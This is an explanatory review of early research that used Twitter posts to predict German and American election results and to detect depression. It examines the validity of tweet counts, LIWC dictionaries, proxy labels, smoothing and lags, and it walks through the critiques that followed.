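# Predicting depression and elections from social media posts: the early studies and whether their measurements were valid

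## How researchers turn posts into measurements

From about 2010, researchers in computer science, political science and psychology began to use Twitter and Facebook posts to try to estimate, among other things, how an electorate would vote and which users were depressed. Tumasjan and colleagues counted the tweets that named each party before the German federal election of 2009. In 2013 De Choudhury and colleagues trained a statistical model on a year of tweets from people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. Polls and clinical interviews already answered such questions, but they were slower and more expensive than collecting posts, which were available by the million.

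Researchers have to argue that the words in a tweet indicate how the writer will vote or whether the writer is ill, because people don't usually tweet to record a vote or report a symptom. Most of the disputes over this work concern that argument.

### Access to Twitter data

Twitter suited the work better than Facebook did. Most accounts were public, and the company let outsiders collect posts in bulk through its API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, date the start of a "golden age" of access to around 2010, when many platforms voluntarily opened APIs. Twitter's was free and had few restrictions. A later academic track let qualified researchers retrieve 10 million tweets a month, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*, and search the whole archive. *This Sample seems to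 be good enough!* (2022) showed that keyword searches on that track returned almost complete samples. WIRED's *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* reported more than 17,500 academic papers based on the platform's data since 2020. Of the 75 mental health studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) reviewed in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, 30 used Twitter and six used Facebook.

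Facebook was the first to restrict access to its data, in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data. Twitter ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The new prices ran from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. Mimizuka and colleagues add that platforms by then also had reason to guard their posts because developers of language models wanted them as training data. The cheapest plan covered 0.3% of what researchers could previously collect free in one day, according to objections that Nieman Lab published, and the enterprise plans cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. In April 2026 the company, now called X, replaced its flat $200 and $5,000 plans with payment by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Customers who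 pay by use can retrieve at most 3 million posts a month.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has restored some access by obliging very large platforms to give eligible researchers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, and Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of that to failures on researcher access. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access and to stop contractually barring them from scraping public posts. The Commission gave it six months from July to deliver (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers are eligible only if they study systemic risks to the European Union, so a team that wanted to repeat an early study of American polls on new tweets might not qualify and would probably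 have to pay for the data.

### The usual procedure

Election studies and depression studies look different on the surface, but the steps are much the same.

1. The researchers choose posts or people. An election study typically collects every post that names a party or candidate within some span of days. A depression study more often picks users first and then gathers what each of them wrote.
2. They turn the text into numbers.
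3. They choose a *ground truth*, the outside facts against which they will check the numbers: vote counts, a questionnaire score, a medical record.
4. They compare the two directly, or they fit a statistical model that links one to the other.
5. They report how close the match was.

Researchers can make different choices at every step. Gayo-Avello (2012) surveyed the election studies in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* and found no accepted way of counting a "vote" on Twitter. Some researchers used the number of tweets, some the number of distinct users, and others a score for how favourable the tweets were. They also disagreed on the ground truth, which was sometimes the popular vote, sometimes the share of seats and sometimes only the polls.

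Ground truth is harder to get in mental health, because there is no public record of who is ill. Many researchers therefore used a *proxy label*, an easily collected sign that takes the place of the ground truth. Of the 75 studies Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 25 relied on signs such as membership of a mental health forum, and 17 on users' own statements, such as "I was diagnosed with...". Fourteen gave people a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from patients' health records. In 33 of the 75, the researchers accepted their first label without checking it further.

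Users can also be wrongly labeled as healthy. Twenty-two studies used people who had not disclosed a condition as their healthy comparison group, but some of them will be ill and have never tweeted about it.

A measure has *construct validity* if it captures what its users say it measures. A count of tweets naming a party is a valid measure of support only if people mostly name the parties they favour. If a scandal doubles the count, the count is tracking attention rather than support. Chancellor and De Choudhury raise the same doubt about a depression hashtag, whose users may have major depressive disorder or may just be interested in the subject.

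### One post, three methods

Suppose a user writes, "Great, the Harbour Alliance wants another tax. I'm not happy." The Harbour Alliance is an invented party, and the user is plainly annoyed with it.

The simplest method is to count the posts that mention each party. A post complaining about a party adds one to its total, just as a post praising it would. To forecast an election from these counts, researchers have to assume either that the mix of praise and complaint is similar for every party, or that parties that get more attention of any kind also tend to get more votes.

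A word-count dictionary is a list of words sorted into categories such as "positive emotion". The best known is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and Martha Francis began to develop in the early 1990s. As Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010) explain in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, human judges built the more subjective lists, and a word stayed in a category if two judges out of three agreed that it belonged. The program, they write, looks up each word in a text, adds one to every category that contains it, and then divides each total by the number of words in the text. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words scores 5.0% on positive emotion.

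The invented post has ten words, so a dictionary that lists "great" and "happy" as positive scores it as 20% positive and 0% negative. That positive score is four times the speech's. Some researchers add a rule for negation. In one version, an emotion word within three words after a "not" counts as its opposite. This rule makes "happy" negative but leaves the sarcastic "great" positive, so the post scores as equally positive and negative even though the taxpayer who wrote it is angry.

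LIWC's makers acknowledge these limits. Tausczik and Pennebaker call such measures "still quite crude" and write that programs like theirs "ignore context, irony, sarcasm, and idioms". They defend the method as probabilistic. A person who really is happy will tend to use several positive words and few angry ones, so misread words matter less over a long text. LIWC's makers therefore advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, and tweets rarely had room for more than that when the limit was 140 characters. Researchers got round the problem by pooling many tweets, which evens out random errors but does not correct errors that run in the same direction, as they will if people are sarcastic about politicians more often than about their friends.

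Dictionaries can also count words that do not express emotion, such as pronouns. Decades before Twitter, the physician Walter Weintraub counted words by hand in medical interviews and speeches and noticed that "I", "me" and "my" were associated with depression. A score based on pronouns avoids the problem of misreading the writer's tone, but it relies on this association holding for the people and the kind of writing being studied.

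The third method is to train a classifier on examples. People label thousands of posts as positive, negative or neutral. The program then adjusts the weight it gives to each feature of the text until its output matches the labels as closely as possible, and applies those weights to new posts. If the features are single words, "not happy" causes much the same problem as before. If they include pairs of words, "not happy" becomes a feature, and so may "great, another" if enough of the labelled posts contained it. Newer classifiers use the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and represent each word based on the words around it. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), which surveys these methods, describes this advantage over fixed word lists. Few of the early depression studies had such tools. The most common choice in the studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed was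 the support vector machine, an older technique that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of cases.

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, compared dictionary scores and ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 with human ratings of sentiment and emotion in 213 news headlines. Even with the negation rule, the dictionary scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-4, given only a plain question about each headline, reached 0.69. Language models have improved a great deal since, and a current one would probably score the invented post correctly.

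Agreement with human readers is a limited test, however. Rathje and colleagues note that they did not show that GPT can detect what a writer feels, and that researchers validated LIWC against a different standard, people's behaviour and self-reports. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested for feeling more directly in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*. They checked dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models against the moods that users of TalkLife, a support network, had tagged on 1.7 million of their own posts. All three kinds of tool made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Human readers also made more errors on men's writing in a separate set of short descriptions of emotional events, choosing the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's texts and 23.6% of women's.

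A tool that makes more errors for one group than another can show a difference in mood where none exists. If it misses 20% of sad posts by women and 30% of sad posts by men, a group of women will look about 14% sadder than an equally sad group of men (0.8 divided by 0.7). Smirnov and colleagues calculated distortions above 10% for 48% of the combinations of tool and mood that they tested. An apparent change in mood on a platform might therefore reflect only a change in who was posting.

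### How a poll chooses people, and how Twitter does

A good opinion poll starts with a random sample of the population. Because the sample is random, the pollster can calculate the likely error, which is about three percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) describes the aim as a survey that "gives everyone in the population an equal voice". Some groups are less likely to respond, so the pollster weights the answers. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers counts twice.

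Polls have problems too. Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2019, according to The Week's *How to read polls like a pro*. Random recruitment still appears to make polls more accurate, though. When Pew compared six online surveys in 2023, the three that let people opt in had about twice the average error of the three that had recruited at random.

A collection of tweets is an extreme opt-in sample, and a person who posts fifty times is counted fifty times unless the researcher counts users instead. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the people observed differ systematically from the people the researcher wants to study. In tweets that Gayo-Avello collected before the American presidential election of 2008, young city dwellers were overrepresented, and they leaned heavily to Obama. Weighting could in principle correct this, but it requires knowing each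 user's age, sex and place of residence, which profiles often omit. Researchers have had to guess sex from first names and ethnicity from surnames. Weighting also cannot recover the opinions of people who never tweet about politics, unless they think like the demographically similar people who do.

### Diagnosis and screening

A clinician diagnoses depression by interviewing the patient. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine listed symptoms over the same two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The clinician also judges whether the symptoms impair the person's life and whether something else, such as a thyroid disorder or bipolar disorder, explains them better.

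The CES-D (Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale) is a screening questionnaire with 20 questions about the past week, and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 60. By convention, a score of 16 or more indicates possible depression, but someone in the first week of a bereavement may well score that high without having the illness. A model that reproduces CES-D scores has therefore matched a screening result, and researchers need separate evidence to show that it predicts diagnosed depression.

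### Scores, and what counts as prediction

Election studies usually report the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares. If a forecast gives three parties 40, 35 and 25% and they win 43, 33 and 24%, the gaps are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the MAE is 2 points.

Depression studies sort people into two groups, so they need other measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and a model flags 90 users, 60 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have the condition (60 out of 90, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (60 out of 100, or 60%). Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition. A third measure, the *AUC*, doesn't depend on a cut-off score. It is the chance that the model gives a random person with the condition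 a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and at 0.8 the model ranks such a pair correctly four times in five.

Most researchers in the mental health review scored their models by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This procedure detects when a model has merely memorised its examples. But the test cases come from the same pool as the training cases, so a good score does not show *external validity*, which means that the finding holds for other people, places, platforms or times. Rathje and colleagues report, for example, that a classifier for moral language trained on tweets worked less well on Reddit comments.

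In 2012, Gayo-Avello surveyed the papers on predicting elections and reported that he had "not found a single paper predicting a future result". The researchers had all analysed elections whose outcome they already knew. Someone who knows the result can easily, even in good faith, choose the search terms, dates and list of parties that happen to fit it. Publishing a forecast before the vote prevents this. Gayo-Avello also objected to comparing the methods with chance. Incumbents often win, so a method adds nothing unless it does better than always predicting that the incumbent will win.

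In the depression studies, "predict" usually means to estimate a label that the researchers already have, such as last month's questionnaire score, from posts that may date from before, during or after the illness. Predicting depression in the ordinary sense would require using only posts that people wrote before they fell ill.

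## Counting party names before the 2009 German election

Germany elected a new parliament on 27 September 2009. Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, had governed for four years with the Social Democrats (SPD). Merkel hoped to replace the SPD with the liberal FDP, and most polls gave that coalition a slight majority. The Greens and the socialist Die Linke also sat in parliament.

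A few months later, four business researchers in Munich reported that they could have estimated the result by counting tweets, because each party's share of mentions was close to its share of the vote (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, 2010). *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) describes their study as the first published attempt to estimate a national election result from Twitter.

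### The count and the result

Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September that named any of the six parties or their better-known politicians. They estimated the election result using only the tweets that named a party, about 70,000 in all. These contained 102,666 party mentions, so a tweet that named two parties evidently counted for both.

The method has one step. A party's predicted share of the vote is its share of the mentions. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011), in *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, a longer version of the paper, give these figures:

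| Party | Share of mentions | Share of vote | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 30.1% | 29.0% | 1.0 |
| SPD | 26.6% | 24.5% | 2.2 |
| FDP | 17.3% | 15.5% | 1.7 |
| Die Linke | 12.4% | 12.7% | 0.3 |
| Greens | 8.0% | 11.4% | 3.3 |
| CSU | 5.6% | 6.9% | 1.3 |

The vote shares add up to 100% because the calculation leaves out everyone who voted for another party. The count ranks the parties correctly, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.65 points. The last polls from six German institutes had errors between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the count did about as well as the least accurate of them. It did much better than predicting that the previous election's results would repeat, which had an error of 3.75 points according to Gayo-Avello (2012) in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*.

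Even a search for a party's name can return unrelated tweets. *Political Elections Under (Social) Fire?* (2019), an analysis of tweets from the 2017 German campaign, reports that a search for "fdp" also returned many Portuguese tweets, because the letters abbreviate a swearword in Portuguese. The researchers discarded about 650,000 tweets. Tumasjan and colleagues kept only tweets in German, but in 2017 Twitter's language labels failed to identify the Portuguese ones.

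A small number of users wrote many of the tweets that Tumasjan and colleagues counted. Half of the 14,056 users posted a single relevant tweet. The 547 users who posted more than 20 times, about 4% of the total, wrote 44% of the messages, and 84 accounts wrote 21%. Tumasjan and colleagues were surprised that these heavy users had not skewed the totals towards their own parties.

"Predicting Elections with Twitter" does not claim that its sample was representative, and it cites a November 2009 survey of German Twitter users in which 64% were men and 67% had a degree. It compares Twitter to a financial market, where prices can be accurate even though the traders are not a cross-section of the public. It argues that users retweet valuable information and follow the people who supply it, and that individual biases cancel out.

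The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that bloggers, unlike traders, have no economic incentive to be accurate. Tumasjan and colleagues answered that markets in play money predict as well as markets in real money, so the prospect of a good reputation may be enough of an incentive. But traders in both kinds of market are betting on the result, unlike most people who tweet about a party. For example, one of the paper's sample tweets, translated as "Only a matter of time until the SPD dissolves", does not estimate the SPD's share of the vote.

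### Emotion words in translation

Tumasjan and colleagues studied the tone of the tweets separately, using the word-count dictionary LIWC. They translated the German tweets into English automatically and combined all the tweets about each politician or party into one text. They measured what percentage of the words in each text fell into each of 12 categories, including positive emotion, anger, tentativeness, work and money.

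The researchers compared the resulting profiles with press coverage of the campaign. Tweets about Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, contained more tentative words than tweets about other politicians, which the researchers connected with his mixed signals about coalition partners. Tweets about Horst Seehofer, the CSU's chairman, scored highest on anger, perhaps because he kept attacking the FDP. Tweets about the finance and economics ministers contained many words about money and work.

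These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the scores were known. Nine politicians and 12 categories give 108 scores, and anyone who follows politics could probably find a news story to suit the unusual ones. The ministers' scores also reflect the subject of the tweets and don't measure what people thought of the ministers.

The 2011 version has a better test. Tumasjan and colleagues calculated how far apart each pair of parties was in the LIWC scores of tweets about them, and compared this with how far apart their election programmes were. They describe a close correspondence, but in their published figures the correlation across the ten pairs (counting the CDU and CSU as one party) is only about 0.5, and some of the mismatches are large. Tweets about the SPD and the free-market FDP were the most similar of any pair, although the two parties' programmes were among the least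 similar. The SPD and Die Linke had similar programmes, but the tweets about them were very different.

The same paper contains a small check on whether emotion words indicate support. Tumasjan and colleagues picked out 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names and 57 with "CDU", whose loyalties were fairly obvious. As expected, the SPD accounts used more negative words in tweets about the CDU (1.4% of words) than in tweets about their own party (0.53%). But they also used slightly more positive words about the CDU (2.01%) than about the SPD (1.79%), so a researcher who relied on positive words would have concluded that they preferred the CDU.

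Tumasjan and colleagues thought that the translation had done little harm, since LIWC counts words and ignores grammar. But its results depend entirely on which words are in the text, and those words came from a translation program. They also acknowledged that they could not tell positive comments from negative ones because they had merged the tweets. The profiles therefore cannot show that people mostly named the parties they favoured, which would have to be true for the count to be valid.

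The researchers also examined which parties people named together, as a possible sign of future coalitions. Users named the CDU and SPD together 1.23 times as often as chance would suggest, and the CDU and FDP 1.04 times as often. Outside its own sister party, the CDU's strongest link was with the SPD, its coalition partner at the time, although the CDU was about to leave that coalition.

### Adding the Pirate Party

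Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count on tweets they had collected themselves during the campaign. For the same dates, they found 178,825 mentions of the six parties, 74% more than in the original study. They could not explain the difference, because the original paper does not describe how its authors obtained the tweets.

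The main result held up in the new collection, where the MAE was 1.51 points, slightly lower than before. But the shares of individual parties differed between the two collections. The Greens had 8.0% of mentions in the first, too low by more than three points, and 14.2% in the second, too high by almost as much. Random variation is very unlikely to produce a six-point gap between samples of this size, so the collection method probably mattered.

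Jungherr and colleagues then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which was three years old, campaigned mainly on internet policy and had never stood in a federal election. It won 2% of the vote, about 850,000 votes, and up to 6% in some university towns and urban centres, according to Quack and Dobusch (2009) in *pirate parties transnational mobilization and german elections*. Geist (2009) notes in *Pirate Party Success in German Election* that it won 13% among men voting for the first time. It was the most mentioned party in Germany on Twitter.

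| Party | Share of mentions | Share of vote | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Party | 34.8% | 2.1% | 32.7 |
| CDU | 18.6% | 28.4% | 9.8 |
| SPD | 14.7% | 24.0% | 9.3 |
| FDP | 11.2% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Greens | 9.3% | 11.1% | 1.8 |
| Die Linke | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.1 |
| CSU | 3.0% | 6.8% | 3.8 |

The errors add up to 65.5 points, an average of 9.4 across the seven parties. Half of the total comes from overestimating the Pirates' share by 33 points. The other half follows from that error, because shares must add up to 100% and the other six parties' shares were therefore too low by the same total. Giving each party an equal seventh of the vote would have produced an average error of only 7.1 points.

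The most likely explanation is selection bias. Jürgens and Jungherr did a network analysis of about four million tweets from the campaign and found that the Pirate Party movement was the most influential group. Its supporters were young and spent a lot of time online, and relatively few other Germans used Twitter yet. The count for the six established parties may have worked because none of them had such a following.

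### Changing the dates

Jungherr and colleagues also objected to the collection dates. The original collection began on a Thursday in August with no particular significance in the campaign and stopped eight days before the vote, and the paper explains neither choice. Every other study in Gayo-Avello's comparison collected data up to the election. Jungherr and colleagues therefore recalculated the error for other periods, leaving out the Pirates to keep the results comparable.

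| Period | Days | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 46 | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 38 | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 17 | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 10 | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3 | 3.34 |

The original dates give the smallest error of the seven periods. Tumasjan and colleagues published after the election and stated no rule for choosing the dates, so readers cannot rule out that they tried several periods and kept the best, although this result does not show that they did.

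Some of the variation is expected, because three days of tweets will give a noisier estimate than five weeks, just as a small poll is noisier than a large one. The first row is a bigger problem for the method, because including the eight days before the election raised the error by 40%, even though those days ought to be the most informative.

Even so, the choice of dates mattered far less than the choice of parties. Changing the dates added at most 1.8 points to the error, and every period gave a better estimate than assuming the previous election's result would repeat. Adding the Pirate Party increased the error by almost eight points.

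### Whether the method depends on polls

Tumasjan and colleagues could argue that it was reasonable to ignore the Pirates, because before the election hardly anyone expected them to win the 5% of the vote needed to enter parliament. Jungherr and colleagues anticipated this defence and wrote that the expectation probably came from opinion polls. If researchers need polls to decide which parties to count, counting tweets is not an independent way to forecast an election. The defence also undermines the original claim, because if mentions reflect political support in general, they should reflect support for the Pirates too.

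The part about polls is slightly too strong. The 2010 paper does state that it counted the six parties represented in parliament, and anyone could have applied that rule in August without consulting a poll. But the rule still uses information from outside Twitter, namely the result of the previous election, and it excludes any new party, however popular. Forecasters have the most use for an extra source of information when a party is new, because they have no earlier result to go by.

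Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) replied in *Where there is a sea there are pirates*. According to Gayo-Avello, they argued that Twitter data should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction had not been the main finding of their earlier paper. He thought they were toning down their conclusions, and noted that the earlier paper's title included the words "predicting elections with Twitter".

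The 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter might complement polls, and prediction was only one of its three research questions. But it also called Twitter "a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment", without limiting the claim to parties that had seats. Neither argument, as Gayo-Avello reports it, explains why mentions should measure support for six parties but fail so badly for a seventh.

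### Attention and support

Other researchers soon tried the count in elections elsewhere, including in the United States. Gayo-Avello found that all of these studies left out minor parties, and their results were still uneven. In 2011 the count was more accurate than predicting a repeat of the previous result in the Irish general election (an error of 5.58 points against 6.26) and in the Dutch Senate election (0.89 against 2.38). It was less accurate in Singapore that year (5.23 against 3.36). *A Bi-level assessment of Twitter in predicting the results of an election* (2022) reports that the Bharatiya Janata Party had the most mentions in the 2020 Delhi state election, but the Aam Aadmi Party won.

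In *Tweets and votes, a special relationship*, Jungherr (2013) went back to the German data with more measures. He counted hashtags for both parties and candidates, as well as the users who posted them, and found "little, if any, systematic relationship" between these counts and the 2009 votes.

In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) examined the next federal election, in September 2013. They counted mentions of eight parties from 1 July to election day: the same six as before plus the Pirates and the AfD, a party critical of the euro that had not stood in 2009. A party's share of mentions differed from its share of the vote by 7.36 points on average, or by 9.68 if only hashtags were counted. Using the 2009 results as the prediction would have given an error of 3.58 points, and the polls were off by little more than one point.

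If one applies the original rule to the published counts and keeps only the six parties in parliament, which leaves out the Pirates and the AfD, the error this time is still about 7.7 points. Most of it comes from the CDU, which had 21% of the six parties' mentions and 38% of their votes, and the FDP, which had 22% of the mentions and 5% of the votes. The FDP attracted attention because it was losing. A week before the federal election it had lost all its seats in the Bavarian state parliament, and people were speculating that the same would happen nationally, as it did.

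Counting only favourable tweets raised the errors to between 13 and 17 points. Jungherr and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They labelled a 1% sample by hand, used a statistical method to estimate the proportion of positive tweets, and counted a kind of hashtag peculiar to German users, who would write "#cdu+" to praise the CDU and "#cdu-" to criticise it. More than three quarters of the plus-sign hashtags praised the AfD or the Pirates, which together won 7% of the vote. These tweets probably did express support, but they came from a small and unusually active part of the electorate. Better sentiment analysis would not have helped, because the hand-labelled tweets gave a poor estimate too.

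Jungherr and colleagues conclude that mentions measure attention to politics, which sometimes goes together with support. They criticise earlier researchers for checking only whether mentions agreed with votes or polls. Such agreement is weak evidence of construct validity if a measure of something else would also produce it. Large parties usually receive more votes and more attention than small ones, so a measure of attention will often rank parties in the order of their votes. Tumasjan and colleagues had come close to this point in 2011, when they wrote that the number of mentions "merely measures the overall attention a party garners".

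The two explanations imply different day-to-day changes in mentions. Support for German parties moved slowly in the polls of 2013, so a measure of support should have moved slowly too. But on a typical day 434 tweets named the FDP, and on its busiest day 18,465 did, while its support in the polls stayed near 5%. Daily mentions had no consistent correlation with the polls, whether the researchers compared the same day or shifted one series by up to four days. Over the campaign, the Greens fell from about 14.5% to 10% in the polls, while their share of hashtag mentions rose from about 4.5% to 7%.

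The peaks in party mentions coincided with political events. Mentions of the CDU, CSU and SPD rose sharply on 1 September, the day of the televised debate between Merkel and the SPD's candidate, and mentions of the FDP rose sharply on 15 September, the day of the Bavarian election. But the evidence that mentions measured attention is weaker than the evidence that they didn't measure support, because the researchers matched peaks to events after the fact and had no separate measure of public attention. They also point out that they studied one uneventful campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and that mentions might follow votes more closely where the most prominent parties online also win the most votes.

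## Tweets about "jobs" and the polls they seemed to follow

*From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) reported that the tone of tweets had followed American opinion polls for much of 2008 and 2009. The group, from Carnegie Mellon University, presented the work in May 2010 at the same conference as Tumasjan and colleagues' German count. They used polls as their ground truth instead of an election result. A daily poll gives researchers hundreds of values to match rather than one set of vote shares, so this looked like a much harder test to pass by luck.

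### Scoring the tweets

O'Connor and colleagues had about a billion tweets. To measure consumer confidence, meaning how optimistic people feel about the economy and their own finances, they selected tweets containing "economy", "job" or "jobs". For politics, the keywords were "Obama" and "McCain".

They scored the tweets with OpinionFinder's dictionary of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. A tweet counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word and as negative if it contained at least one negative word, so some tweets counted as both. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. A day with 300 positive and 150 negative "jobs" tweets would score 2.

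Scoring tweets this way produced many mistakes. For example, the dictionary lists the noun "will" as weakly positive, so thousands of tweets counted as positive because they contained the verb "will". O'Connor and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out over many tweets, unless some groups of people write in dialects that are harder to score.

### Smoothing and lag

The daily scores jumped around far more than the polls did, so the researchers adjusted them in two ways. *Smoothing* replaces each day's score with the average of that day and the days just before it. A *lag* shifts one series in time, to check whether tweets change before polls do. An invented example shows what the two adjustments can do:

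| Day | Tweet score | Three-day average | Poll (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | 46 |
| 2 | 7 | | 47 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 48 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 48 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 46 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 46 |

Pairing each three-day average with the same day's poll gives a correlation of −0.45. Pairing it with the poll two days later gives a correlation of 1. Without smoothing, the same two-day shift gives only 0.66. If tweets do change two days before polls, the smoothing and shift have revealed a real relation. But a researcher who tries many windows and shifts will also find some that produce a high correlation between two unrelated series.

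### What O'Connor and colleagues found

| Tweets containing | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "jobs" | Gallup's economic confidence index, 2008–2009 | 0.79 |
| "jobs" | University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, 2008–2009 | 0.64 |
| "Obama" | Obama's job approval, 2009 | 0.73 |
| "Obama" | Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | −0.08 |

Both results for "jobs" use 30-day smoothing, and the Michigan figure also pairs the tweets with survey results from 50 days later. The two surveys had a correlation of 0.86 at their best alignment, so the tweets tracked the Michigan index less closely than Gallup's poll did.

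Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with the idea that tweets measured economic opinion. With 15-day smoothing and no lag, "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with the Gallup index, but "job" had a correlation of only 0.10 and "economy" 0.07. The researchers read some of the tweets and could not explain the difference. In the election data, the number of tweets naming Obama correlated with his support (0.79), but so did the number naming his opponent, John McCain (0.74). O'Connor and colleagues suggested that mentions of both names were signs of election news, most of which was good for Obama. Jungherr and colleagues later interpreted mentions of German parties similarly, as a measure of attention.

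The researchers also tried to forecast the Gallup index a month ahead, using only earlier data. Forecasts from tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual values, compared with 0.804 for forecasts from the index's own past. Combining the two gave 0.810, so the tweets would have added almost nothing for anyone who already had the poll.

### Why unrelated series often match

O'Connor and colleagues argued that if tweets and polls moved at random relative to each other, the correlations would stay close to zero at every lag. That holds if each day's value is independent of the last, but not if each value builds on the one before. Suppose two people each toss a coin every day and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. Neither person's tosses affect the other's, but after two years both totals may well have drifted far from zero, and if they drifted in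 the same direction they will be strongly correlated.

The statistician Udny Yule described this "nonsense correlation" in 1926. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites a calculation that correlations between two long random walks of this kind have a standard deviation of about 0.49. A correlation of 0.5 in either direction is therefore unremarkable. A longer series doesn't reduce this spread, because each new total is mostly made up of old tosses.

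Smoothing causes a similar problem. The hundreds of daily values were a much weaker test than they seemed, because two neighbouring 30-day averages share 29 of their 30 days, and two years contain only about 24 averages that don't overlap. Consumer confidence also made few large movements in that time. It fell through 2008 and began to recover in early 2009, so anything on Twitter that happened to fall and rise at about the same times would have correlated with it.

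### Repeating the "jobs" study

The most thorough re-examination came from researchers who had believed in the result. Some of them had reported in 2015 that the match between "jobs" tweets and the Michigan survey lasted through 2011, and that it was even closer (0.84) for a single question about national business conditions. When they added later years, the correlation became small and negative. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why and to restore the original correlation in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*.

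They took a random sample of 500 "jobs" tweets a day from 2008 to mid-2014 and obtained the Michigan survey's daily responses. Although their tweets came from a different supplier, they reproduced the early result using the original dictionary, smoothing and lag. The correlation for 2008 and 2009 was 0.65, compared with the original 0.64.

They first thought that irrelevant tweets had drowned out the relevant ones. They wrote a program to sort the tweets by topic, and it agreed with hand labels for about 75% of a test sample. On average, 28% of the tweets were about the writer's own work, 27% were job advertisements and only 8% were about news or politics. Another 12%, such as tweets about Steve Jobs or the television programme *Dirty Jobs*, had nothing to do with employment. The remaining 24% were mostly links to articles and lists.

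They then correlated each group's score with the Michigan index for 2008 and 2009, using three ways of calculating the score:

| Tweets | Positive ÷ negative | (Positive − negative) ÷ all | Positive ÷ (positive + negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Personal | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Advertisements | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
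| Other | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

With the original formula, in the first column, the advertisements matched consumer confidence best. Tweets about Steve Jobs and the like did better than tweets about the economy, and when people wrote about their own jobs the correlation was slightly negative. (Another table in the paper gives the irrelevant tweets 0.19 and the "other" tweets 0.42, but the authors' discussion suggests that they swapped two rows there.)

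Employers may post more and cheerier advertisements when the economy is improving, but Conrad and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result for advertisements, because the correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.24 when they changed the formula. For all tweets together, the same change reduced the correlation from 0.65 to zero. The formula in the last column reduced it to 0.48, even though that formula always ranks individual days in the same order as the original one.

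The choice of dictionary mattered less. Three dictionaries gave correlations between 0.56 and 0.66 for all tweets, whether the researchers counted tweets or words. Two newer tools gave results further apart, 0.54 for VADER, which was designed for social media, and 0.18 for TextBlob, which was trained on film reviews.

Conrad and colleagues also tried smoothing windows from 1 to 100 days and shifted the tweets by up to 100 days in either direction relative to the survey. The correlation was highest with the longest windows and with tweets about 100 days ahead of the survey. The researchers could think of no reason why Twitter users would react to economic news three months before everyone else, though a lead of a few days would be plausible.

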